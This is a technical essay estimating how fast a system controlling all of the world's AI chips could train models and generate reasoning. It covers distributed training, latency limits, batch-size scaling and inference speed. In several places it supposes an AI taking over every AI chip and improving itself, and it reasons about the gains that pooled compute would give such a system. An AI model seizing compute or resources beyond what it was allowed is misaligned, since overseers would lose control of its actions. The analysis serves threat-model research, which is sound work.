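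The share of useful work depends mostly on the number of chips per learner. Sixteen learners with 2.4 million chips between them achieve about the same share as one elastic learner with 150,000. If this pattern continued, a system with 40 million chips would need about 270 learners to keep 88% of its capacity doing useful work.

The same framework might help a system that acquired more computers in the middle of a training run. The researchers tested this with a small model and four permanent learners, adding others for part of the run. When the extra learners quadrupled the compute for half of the total work, training time fell to 62% of the original. The best possible result is 62.5% (half the work at normal speed and half at four times that speed), so almost none of the extra compute was wasted. Ordinary data parallelism took 80% of the original time, and adding only one learner made it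 slower than adding none.

### What Google trained for real

The real experiments were much smaller, on the order of a thousand chips. In the main test of distance, Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training went about as fast as it did with all the learners in one data centre. This is a stronger finding than the comparison with data parallelism, which was more than 10 to 20 times slower over the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run of that kind would arrange more bandwidth in advance.

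Google published speeds but no quality results for the 12-billion-parameter model. It tested quality on versions of its Gemma 4 models, which averaged 64.1% on benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with conventional training. The largest models in the comparison were dense models with 9 billion parameters. With Decoupled DiLoCo, they scored 68.0% on text tasks and 55.3% on image tasks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% with conventional training.

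### The cost of adding more nodes

Splitting training across more separate nodes generally produces a worse model for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI used earlier experiments with DiLoCo to estimate that training on eight nodes instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplied the compute needed by 1.5, 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times as much as one node. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and no experiment has come close to that number of nodes.

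The newer results suggest that the penalty at eight nodes can be smaller. When Google trained a model with 2 billion parameters in the conventional way, using ten times as many tokens raised its average text score by 6.7 points, from 55.1% to 61.8%. At that rate, a 1.5-fold loss of compute should lower the score by roughly 1 point. With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.7 points behind conventional training on 26 billion tokens, but 0.3 points ahead on 260 billion and 0.4 ahead on 1.3 trillion. Differences this small could be due to chance, but a 1.5-fold loss should have been visible in the longer runs. With 16 learners, some scores fell slightly. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce that loss.

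Epoch AI's rule still gives a cautious estimate for W. The 270 learners that would limit disruption from failures would need about 3 times as much compute as a single cluster without failures. Forty larger learners, with a million chips each, would need only about 2 times as much, but each failure would interrupt more of the system, and the share of useful work would fall to about 60%. Either way, around 30% of W's capacity would go toward progress on the model.

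A leading developer with 6 million H100e would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it used learners of the same size, W would have 6.7 times as many of them, but by Epoch AI's rule each unit of W's compute would contribute about a third less than the developer's. This would reduce the advantage from pooling from 6.7 times to about 4.6 times. In a worse case, where the developer's chips worked as one cluster with no penalty and W was split into 10,000 nodes, pooling would give almost no advantage.

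These estimates go far beyond the evidence. W has more than 10,000 times as many chips as Google used in its real experiments, and the models in those experiments were tiny compared with the leading ones. The estimates also assume that a training run can make good use of 40 million connected chips, which depends on how large a batch can usefully be and how many updates must be done one after another.

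## A training run on all the world's chips, worked out on paper

Nobody can test a training run on 40 million chips, but researchers can calculate how one would go. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) used a mathematical model of distributed training to estimate how large a run could be if it had to finish within three months. They found that on H100-era hardware, efficiency begins to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that a run of more than about 2 × 10^31 FLOP would miss the deadline on any number of chips because too many of its steps have to happen in order.

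### What can be split and what cannot

Training is serial in two ways. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Within an update, the examples pass forward through the model's layers in order, and the corrections then pass back through them in reverse. More chips can shorten the work inside a layer, but the next layer still can't start without its result.

There are four ways to divide the rest of the work.

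| Method | What each group of chips handles | When groups exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch, with a full copy of the model | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the layers | Each time examples pass to another group's layers |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of the matrices in every layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", parts of the model that only some tokens pass through | At every layer |

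Large runs combine these methods because the number of chips is the product of the separate splits, while the communication each split requires only adds to the total. The Falcon-180B training run, for example, split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, using 4,096 chips.

The pieces can't shrink forever, because moving the data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. At 8-bit precision, an H100's memory can supply numbers as fast as the chip can process them only if the matrices have at least about 896 rows and columns. The links to other chips are even slower than the memory.

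If a whole batch went through a pipeline of eight groups of layers as one piece, seven groups would always be idle. Engineers avoid this by cutting the batch into many small pieces that follow one another, but that again makes the matrices smaller.

With W, a batch of 4 million tokens, roughly the size OpenAI used for GPT-3, would supply one token for every ten chips.

### The time floor

However the chips share the work, a training run has a minimum duration:

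training time ≥ number of updates × shortest possible time per update

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated both factors. The number of updates is D/B, where D is the number of training tokens and B is the batch size in tokens. For D they used the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers derived in 2022. Under this rule, the best use of training compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs 20N/B updates.

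In their simplified model, each of the L layers has two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two rounds of multiplication on the way back. That makes 4L delays in a row, each lasting at least t:

training time ≥ (20N/B) × 4Lt

In tests on an A100, the predecessor of the H100, one multiplication took at least about 4.5 microseconds, however small it was. The estimate doubles this to 9 microseconds to allow for the network. With 100 layers, an update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows 2.2 billion updates in three months. At 4 million tokens each, those updates could train a model with about 440 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

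Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calls this limit the "latency wall". Training for longer raises the limit, but adding chips doesn't. Doubling the duration allows twice as many parameters and twice as many tokens, and therefore four times the compute. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely train for more than six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end.

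Efficiency falls long before a run reaches the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to split a given run across chips. They count a run as efficient until each chip does less than 80% of the work it could sustain alone. With H100s, that range ends at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and at 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The main cause is limited bandwidth between machines.

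Faster chips don't always allow larger efficient training runs. The older A100 can train dense models efficiently up to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly further than the H100, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its links.

Beyond this point, extra chips still shorten training, but each one helps less. Efficiency falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. At the latency wall, adding chips no longer shortens training.

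Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, because small errors in the assumptions have large effects. The wall depends on the square of B/L, so a batch ten times larger would raise it a hundredfold. They also left out chip failures, so the results are optimistic.

### How large a batch can usefully be

A larger batch reduces the number of updates needed, but only up to a point. Each example gives slightly different corrections, and averaging over the batch cancels some of the differences. In a small batch, the differences that remain are large compared with the correction the examples share, so doubling the batch makes each update about twice as useful and halves the number needed. Once the average is accurate, more examples hardly change it, and the number of updates stops falling much.

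Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI expressed this as a formula in 2018:

improvement per update = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

When B equals the noise scale, B_noise, an update achieves half of the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times the computation produces less than twice the progress. The critical batch size is the region where returns start to diminish like this, though researchers disagree about the exact point.

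McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a quick way to estimate the noise scale, which is to divide the total variance of the individual examples' gradients by the squared length of their average. As a model improves, the average gradient shrinks relative to the noise, so larger batches become useful later in training. In line with this, *OpenGNS* (2026) reports that models of different sizes have similar noise scales at the same loss, or prediction error.

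However, the quick estimate is a poor guide to the actual number, because it assumes a simpler update rule than developers use and a loss that curves equally in every direction. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) recommends it only for intuition about where the benefits of a larger batch start to diminish.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), using OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training from versions saved at different stages, running each for 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This limit started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The quick estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

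Other experiments compared whole training runs. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, defined the critical batch as the size at which training needs 20% more updates than it would with perfect scaling. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model. It grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.47. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used a different definition and training method and got nearly the same exponent, 0.46.

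The newest results mostly fit this pattern. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula to 246 combinations of model size, data and batch size, and again found that the critical batch grows with data and hardly with model size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports nearly the same loss for every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The rule from Zhang and colleagues predicts a critical batch of about 1.2 million tokens for such a run, so it may underestimate the critical batch somewhat.

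Training on a hundred times as much data requires about ten times as many updates under the square-root rule, but a hundred times as many if the critical batch stays at 17 million tokens, where it levelled off in the OLMo models. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether their OLMo curve is compatible with the square-root rule.

### What has changed since 2024

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's thresholds assume that batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, which is the cube root of the data. When Epoch AI put the faster growth found by Zhang and colleagues into the model, the point where efficiency falls moved from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. An even steeper rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek moves it to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. The evidence for all these rules comes from far smaller runs, and the largest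 in the study by Zhang and colleagues used about 25 billion tokens.

Training methods have also improved. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer updates and a slightly better result by starting with a small batch and doubling it twice as the critical batch size grew. Newer optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates, also help a little. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than the standard AdamW, and that this advantage persists beyond the critical batch size.

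*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (October 2026) suggests that much of the serial work may lie in a tiny part of the problem. In one experiment, making the batch 16 times larger partway through training made the model worse. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 0.001% of directions where the loss curves most sharply removed up to 59.5% of the damage over the next stretch of training. If this works in large models, a system could make frequent updates in those few directions and rare ones everywhere else. In the same study, no rule for adjusting Muon to a new batch size worked in every setting, so very large batches would still need a lot of trial and error.

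Nvidia's fastest links have also improved, from joining 8 chips in the H100 generation to 72 in its Blackwell racks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that if these links could join any number of H100s, dense models would train efficiently up to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting all delays to a tenth without extending the links would raise the limit only to 10^29 FLOP. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31. According to Epoch AI, delays have improved more slowly than any other aspect of the hardware since 2017.

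Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers, which shortens the chain of sequential steps within each update. Little published research shows how much this would reduce the models' quality.

### Three months on every chip

At 30% of its peak rate, W would perform 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second, or about 9.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. That is nearly five times the original efficiency threshold for dense models, but about 1/200 of the latency wall. The run would still be well within the efficient range if the batch can grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found.

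An efficiency of 30% is plausible even with the original threshold. At 50 to 60% of peak, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would occupy four or five million H100s for three months. W has eight to ten times as many chips, which would roughly halve the efficiency, to 25 to 30%, by the root rule above.

Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would have 28 trillion parameters and train on 560 trillion tokens, 38 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A leading developer with 6 million H100e could perform 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time. Pooling would therefore allow about 2.6 times as many parameters and tokens as that developer could manage alone.

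This calculation treats W as one cluster, but light travels less than two kilometres through optical fibre in 9 microseconds. Between sites 10,000 kilometres apart, a message and its reply take about a tenth of a second. If the sites exchanged results at every update, they could make at most 79 million updates in three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run would need 140 million updates and could not finish in that time. It would need only 16 million with batches of 35 million tokens, the size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's growth rule gives.

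DiLoCo could avoid most of these delays, but by Epoch AI's cautious rule, splitting W into 270 learners would make the run only as effective as one of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP on a single cluster.

Pooling can make up for very slow chips. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) applied the same model to the GTX 580, a graphics card from the time of the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. About 16 million of them, costing $5 billion, could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP, more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, in three months.

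### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If a run of 10^26 FLOP could be divided perfectly across chips, W could finish it in 42 minutes at its peak rate, or in 2.3 hours at 30% of that rate.

The updates would take much longer. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would have about 0.9 trillion parameters and train on 18 trillion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found that the trade-off between data and updates fits a curve well:

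(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of updates and D is the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. S_min is the number of updates with an unlimited batch, and D_min is the number of tokens with a small one. Combining this curve with the rule from Zhang and colleagues gives an S_min of about 93,000, rounded here to 100,000. Google assumed one second per update in its simulation of Decoupled DiLoCo. At that pace, 100,000 updates take 28 hours.

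Getting close to this minimum requires enormous batches, and they add computation. The best compromise is the batch at which the chips finish the arithmetic for each update just as its one second runs out. Solving for that batch gives a simple result:

shortest time = arithmetic time + S_min × time per update

Arithmetic time is how long the original 10^26 FLOP would take if the work divided perfectly among all the chips. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the updates as the serial part.

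| Chips (H100e) | Arithmetic time | Minimum time for updates | Shortest total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million (one leading developer) | 15.4 hours | 27.8 hours | 43 hours | 1 |
| 18 million | 5.1 hours | 27.8 hours | 33 hours | 1.3 |
| 40 million (W) | 2.3 hours | 27.8 hours | 30 hours | 1.4 |
| without limit | approaches zero | 27.8 hours | 28 hours | 1.6 |

With 6.7 times as many chips, the system would finish only 1.4 times as fast. Even that estimate is optimistic, because on W the best batch would be about 2 billion tokens and the model would have to process 13 times as many tokens in total. Nobody has tested the curve this far from the critical batch size.

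The time per update matters a great deal. If an update took a tenth of a second, the developer would need 18 hours and W would need about 5, a speed-up of 3.6. But if the critical batch stayed at 17 million tokens, the run would need about 1.1 million updates to avoid wasting data. At one second each, those updates would take almost 13 days.

A system with W could also use its spare chips to train a larger model on less data. Bergsma and colleagues note that this is the quickest way to reach a given loss if training time depends only on the number of updates. Under Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla formula, a model with ten times as many parameters would reach the same loss with about a quarter of the tokens. It would need less than three times the compute but only half as many updates, so W could finish in about 20 hours instead of 30. However, a larger model would probably need more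 time per update, and it would take more compute to run after training.

Pooling shortens a very large run much more, because as runs get larger, the arithmetic they require grows faster than the number of updates. The run that occupies W for three months has an S_min of only about 570,000. At one second per update, it would take a leading developer 20 months and W a little over three months, a speed-up of 6.3. If a model this large needed five seconds per update, the speed-up would still be about 5.

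The system could also train many models at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. In three months, W could complete about 940 separate runs of 10^26 FLOP, each on about 42,000 H100e.

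## How fast one model can produce one line of thought

Adding chips shortens a training run until the serial updates take up most of the time. A single chain of thought stops getting faster much sooner, at tens or hundreds of chips instead of millions.

A language model has to write tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, and it needs its weights for every token. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but an H100 can keep only about 50 megabytes in the fast cache near its arithmetic units. The chip therefore has to read the weights from memory again for each new token (Talpade, 2026, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*).

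### The memory bound

This reading sets a minimum time for each token:

time per token ≥ bytes of active parameters / memory bandwidth

The active parameters are the ones a token passes through, which in a mixture-of-experts model are only part of the total.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 30 milliseconds to read the 100 gigabytes of weights for each token and can write at most 33 tokens per second, ignoring that the model would not fit in its 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight chips that each read an eighth of the weights could write about 270 tokens per second. If speed kept rising in proportion to the number of chips, the 40 million chips of W would write more than a billion tokens per second.

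The arithmetic takes far less time than the reading. A token needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 in total, which an H100 can do in 0.2 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are idle for the other 29.8 milliseconds. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a model with 7 billion parameters on an older A100, where memory limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens per second, while the arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000.

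The bound also predicts the speed of small devices well. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second and runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The result, 19 tokens per second, is within the range people observe on current high-end phones.

Long chains of thought are somewhat slower, because the model also has to read stored results for all the text so far. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, these results take up about 16 gigabytes after 64,000 tokens. If each parameter takes one byte, that adds only 4% to the data the model has to read.

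### Why more chips stop helping

With tensor parallelism, the chips that share a model have to exchange results several times per layer. Adding chips reduces the time spent reading the model's weights from memory, but the exchanges take longer.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, put both effects into one formula. For N chips and a model with L layers, in its simplest version,

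time per token = L × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes / (N × bandwidth)

The 4 is the number of exchanges per layer. Each exchange involves about √N chips, because cutting the matrices along both dimensions is most efficient. The chips pass their results around a ring twice, and each hop takes about a microsecond (µs). The table applies the formula to the 100-billion-parameter model, assuming it has 100 layers.

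| Chips | Exchanges | Reading weights | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 29.9 ms | 29.9 ms | 33 |
| 8 | 1.5 ms | 3.7 ms | 5.2 ms | 193 |
| 18 | 2.6 ms | 1.7 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 64 | 5.6 ms | 0.5 ms | 6.1 ms | 165 |
| 256 | 12.0 ms | 0.1 ms | 12.1 ms | 83 |

The model is fastest with 18 chips, and every chip added after that slows it down. The last row exaggerates the decline, because engineers would connect a large group of chips as a branching tree, in which delays grow more slowly. But exchanges between chips would still take longer than they do with 18.

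Erdil's full model includes fixed delays of about 11 microseconds for starting each calculation and exchange. With 400 exchanges per token, these delays add 4.3 milliseconds to each token and cut the peak speed to a little under 120 tokens per second.

Erdil used the full model to find the highest possible speed of several well-known models on H100s, regardless of cost. The figures include the speedup from speculative decoding, a shortcut explained below.

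| Model | Highest speed (tokens per second) | Best number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 |
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 106 | 460 |

None of these models could use more than 460 chips for one chain of thought, which is about one chip in 87,000 of W.

At the peak, the time per token is roughly proportional to the cube root of the reading time on one chip and to the two-thirds power of the total exchange delay. Doubling the memory bandwidth therefore cuts that time by about 20%, while halving the delay of every exchange cuts it by 37%. Erdil cites Groq's chips as support. They have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100, but in 2024 they were only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based services.

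A study from Nvidia, *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), assumes shorter delays. It assumes that 128 chips could complete an exchange in 1.5 microseconds, a figure based on specialised low-latency links, and leaves out software delays. In its model, Llama 3.1 405B reaches 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. The study does not go beyond 128 chips per layer because the exchanges would take too long.

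Even under these assumptions, faster memory helps only up to a point. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and with three exchanges per layer, the exchanges alone take 0.57 milliseconds per token. That caps the speed at about 1,760 tokens per second, however fast the memory is. Davies and colleagues concluded that new kinds of memory and very large chips could bring large models to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second with long texts. They expected that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that generate tokens in parallel.

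The difference between the two studies comes mostly from the exchange delay, so better engineering can raise the maximum speed a good deal. *SiFAR* (2026), for example, proposes a way for chips to combine results without the usual synchronisation. A system that only acquired more ordinary chips would not get this benefit.

### The fastest models of 2026

Cerebras, an American chip company, avoids many of the exchanges by making each chip from an entire silicon wafer. The wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory beside the arithmetic units, and Talpade puts the memory's bandwidth at tens of petabytes per second. At 20 petabytes per second, reading 100 gigabytes of weights would take 5 microseconds.

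In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service for a small group of customers that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on these wafers at up to 750 tokens per second. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, so the standard speed is presumably about 54 tokens per second. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the service is also 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode.

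Open models have run even faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, nearly seven times the speed of cloud services that use GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes. By October, *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gave a range of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models with several trillion parameters.

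| Model and service | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), standard | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5, standard | about 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 |
| Kimi K2.6, on Cerebras wafers | 981 |
| Models with several trillion parameters, on Cerebras wafers | 1,000 to over 2,000 |

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives the standard speed of Kimi K3. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights fill about 32 wafers, and each token has to pass through them in turn. At 1,000 tokens per second, each token takes a millisecond, hundreds of times as long as reading the weights would take. Memory is therefore no longer the main limit on these machines, and most of the time must go to other steps, such as the arithmetic and the transfers within and between wafers.

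Anthropic offers a smaller speed-up without a change of model. Its *Fast mode* describes a "faster inference configuration" that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. It does little to shorten the wait for the first token, since the model must first process the prompt. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that these models are up to 30% faster than their predecessors at standard speed, and that fast mode doubles their price. The first version of fast mode cost up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

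### What speed costs in throughput

A fast service uses more computing capacity per token because it processes fewer texts at once, so it produces fewer tokens each time it reads the model's weights. In the model by Davies and colleagues, 128 chips can run Llama 3.1 405B at 776 tokens per second for one user. The same chips can serve about 12,000 users at 28 tokens per second each, for a total of 337,000 tokens per second. The single fast chain of thought therefore uses more than 400 times as much capacity per token.

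Running a model slightly below its maximum speed sacrifices much less total output. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, reducing the speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user raised total output per watt almost 30-fold. A system that needed to think fast would probably run at a slightly lower speed to keep most of its capacity for other work.

Newer hardware also loses a smaller share of its total throughput when it serves each user faster. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* compares H100s with Nvidia's GB300 racks, which have 20 times the total throughput when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times at 120. The GB300 racks therefore keep five times as large a share of their throughput as the H100s do when the speed per user rises from 40 to 120.

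Wafers have a similar trade-off. Davies and colleagues estimated that designs of this kind would be nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary chips at low speeds. Cerebras has since reduced the cost by having GPUs process the prompts, so that the wafers only generate text. In one service, this produced five times as many tokens per megawatt without slowing generation. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras promises up to ten times the throughput per watt from its next machine, the CS-4.

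The world has far fewer of these machines than GPUs. Talpade mentions plans for 700 megawatts of data centre capacity, less than 2% of the power that W needs. If a system took over every AI chip, it could run some of its chains of thought on wafers, but most of its chips would be GPUs.

### Why tokens per second is a poor measure of thought

People speak at roughly 150 words per minute and read silently at about 240. If a token is three-quarters of a word, people speak at a little over 3 tokens per second and read at a little over 5. At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes more than 200 times as fast as a person talks and 140 times as fast as a person reads. At its standard speed, it writes 16 times as fast as a person talks.

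These ratios are a poor measure of how much faster the model thinks, because people put only part of their thought into words. A person can recognise a face or notice that a chess position is lost without any inner monologue, while a model may write hundreds of tokens to reach a similar judgement.

Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same problem. Er compared GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Ultrafast generates tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5, but it completed the exam 7 times as fast.

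A task also usually involves more than writing. On GDP-Val, a test of professional tasks, Cerebras found that Ultrafast completed the work 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12% of the original time went to other things, such as running programs and waiting for files. In that case, even an infinitely fast model would complete these tasks less than 9 times as fast as the standard service.

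The time to finish a whole task is therefore a better measure, though it depends on the task. A model that works out a mathematical proof entirely in text would finish nearly 14 times as fast. A chain of a million tokens takes about five hours at 54 tokens per second and 22 minutes at 750 tokens per second.

### Speculative decoding

The serial limit applies to the large model's steps, and one step can produce more than one token. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. It can do this because the guesses already exist, like the tokens of a prompt. Erdil describes a procedure that leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged:

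1. The small model writes a short draft, one token at a time, and records the probability q that it gave each token.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass and computes its own probability p for each token.
3. Starting from the first token, the software accepts each one with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is larger than q. It stops at the first rejection.
4. It replaces the rejected token with one drawn from the tokens that the small model had underrated, and discards the rest of the draft.

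If the draft has γ tokens and each has the same chance α of acceptance, then

expected tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and seven draft tokens, one pass produces about 4 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting adds 70% to the time of each pass, so the overall speed-up is about 2.3. Longer drafts don't help much, because an early rejection wastes every drafted token after it. Even if drafting took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 5.

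Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. His full model predicts that speculative decoding would raise Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at nearly the same cost per token, and Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95. Developers already use the method widely, so a self-improving AI could not count on getting the same speedup again. Cerebras says the speed of Kimi K2.6 on wafers already includes it.

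### Smaller models, parallel writing and shorter reasoning

A smaller model runs faster, but less than proportionally, because the exchange delays shrink more slowly than the weights. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size runs about twice as fast. The rule fits real services fairly well. In 2024, the fastest Nvidia-based provider ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, close to the 135 that the rule gives for the larger model based on the smaller one's speed.

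Sparser models run faster for their size. DeepSeek-V3 is larger than Llama 3.1 405B, but Erdil gives it a higher top speed because each token passes through only a small part of it. Storing each parameter in half as many bits typically cuts the time per token by another 20%. Running two parts of each layer in parallel, as Google's PaLM models did, can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. By Erdil's approximation, that makes the model about 1.6 times as fast.

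Diffusion language models start with a block of masked or random tokens and improve all of them together over several rounds, so the number of serial steps depends on the number of rounds and not directly on the length of the text. In 2025 Inception Labs reported 1,109 tokens per second for its small programming model, Mercury Coder Mini, on ordinary H100s. But when later words depend heavily on earlier ones, as in a long calculation, the model may need many rounds to make them consistent and so lose much of its speed advantage.

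Training can also shorten the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a developer can lower the model's score slightly for every token it writes, so that it learns to leave out steps that don't improve its answers. Newer models have made large savings in tokens, though it is hard to know how much came from such penalties. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, at a medium effort setting, matched the best score of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software engineering test with 76% fewer output tokens. At the same number of tokens per second, writing that output would take about a quarter of the time.

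None of these methods needs the world's computing power to run. But developing them takes research and training, so pooled computing could help a system find better versions sooner.

### Spreading one model over the planet

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and opposite points on the Earth's surface are about 20,000 kilometres apart. A signal therefore takes at least 100 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world. If a model had to send one such message per token, it could write at most 10 tokens per second, only about three times as fast as a person talks.

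In practice it would be slower. Suppose one data centre holds the first half of the layers and another, on the opposite side of the globe, holds the second half. The intermediate results have to cross the planet, and then the chosen token has to come back before the first site can start on the next one. These two crossings per token limit the model to 5 tokens per second. With speculative decoding at an 80% acceptance rate, the limit would rise to 25. Laser links between satellites would help a little, since light travels about 1.5 times as fast in a vacuum as in fibre.

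Splitting every layer between the two sites would be far slower. The 100-layer model needs 400 exchanges per token, and at 100 milliseconds each they take 40 seconds. A chain of 6,000 tokens would take almost three days, while a smaller model on eight chips can write one that long in 30 seconds.

For the same reason, a faster model must fit within a shorter distance. At 750 tokens per second, light in fibre can travel 267 kilometres in the time available for one token, so two sites that each hold half the layers could be at most 133 kilometres apart. If the chips also had to make 400 exchanges per token, a signal could travel about 670 metres during each exchange. At 10,000 tokens per second, with the same number of exchanges, it could travel only 50 metres. These distances leave no time for computation, so the real machine would have to be smaller.

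A system with W would have no reason to spread a single chain of thought so widely. At 4 bits per parameter, even Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of 18 H100s in one room. The system would do best to run each chain on the fastest machine it could find and use the other chips for separate copies of the model.

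## What 950 agents working at once can and cannot speed up

Separate copies of a model are most useful for jobs with independent parts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported one such job, in which about 950 agents searched DNA data for less than a day. An agent is a copy of a model that works through an assigned task with tools such as programs and databases.

### A search through 1.9 billion protein clusters

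The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and started from a single brief to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that every task had one agent to carry it out and another to check the work, and that the agents could add tasks along the way. From a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, the agents picked out about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

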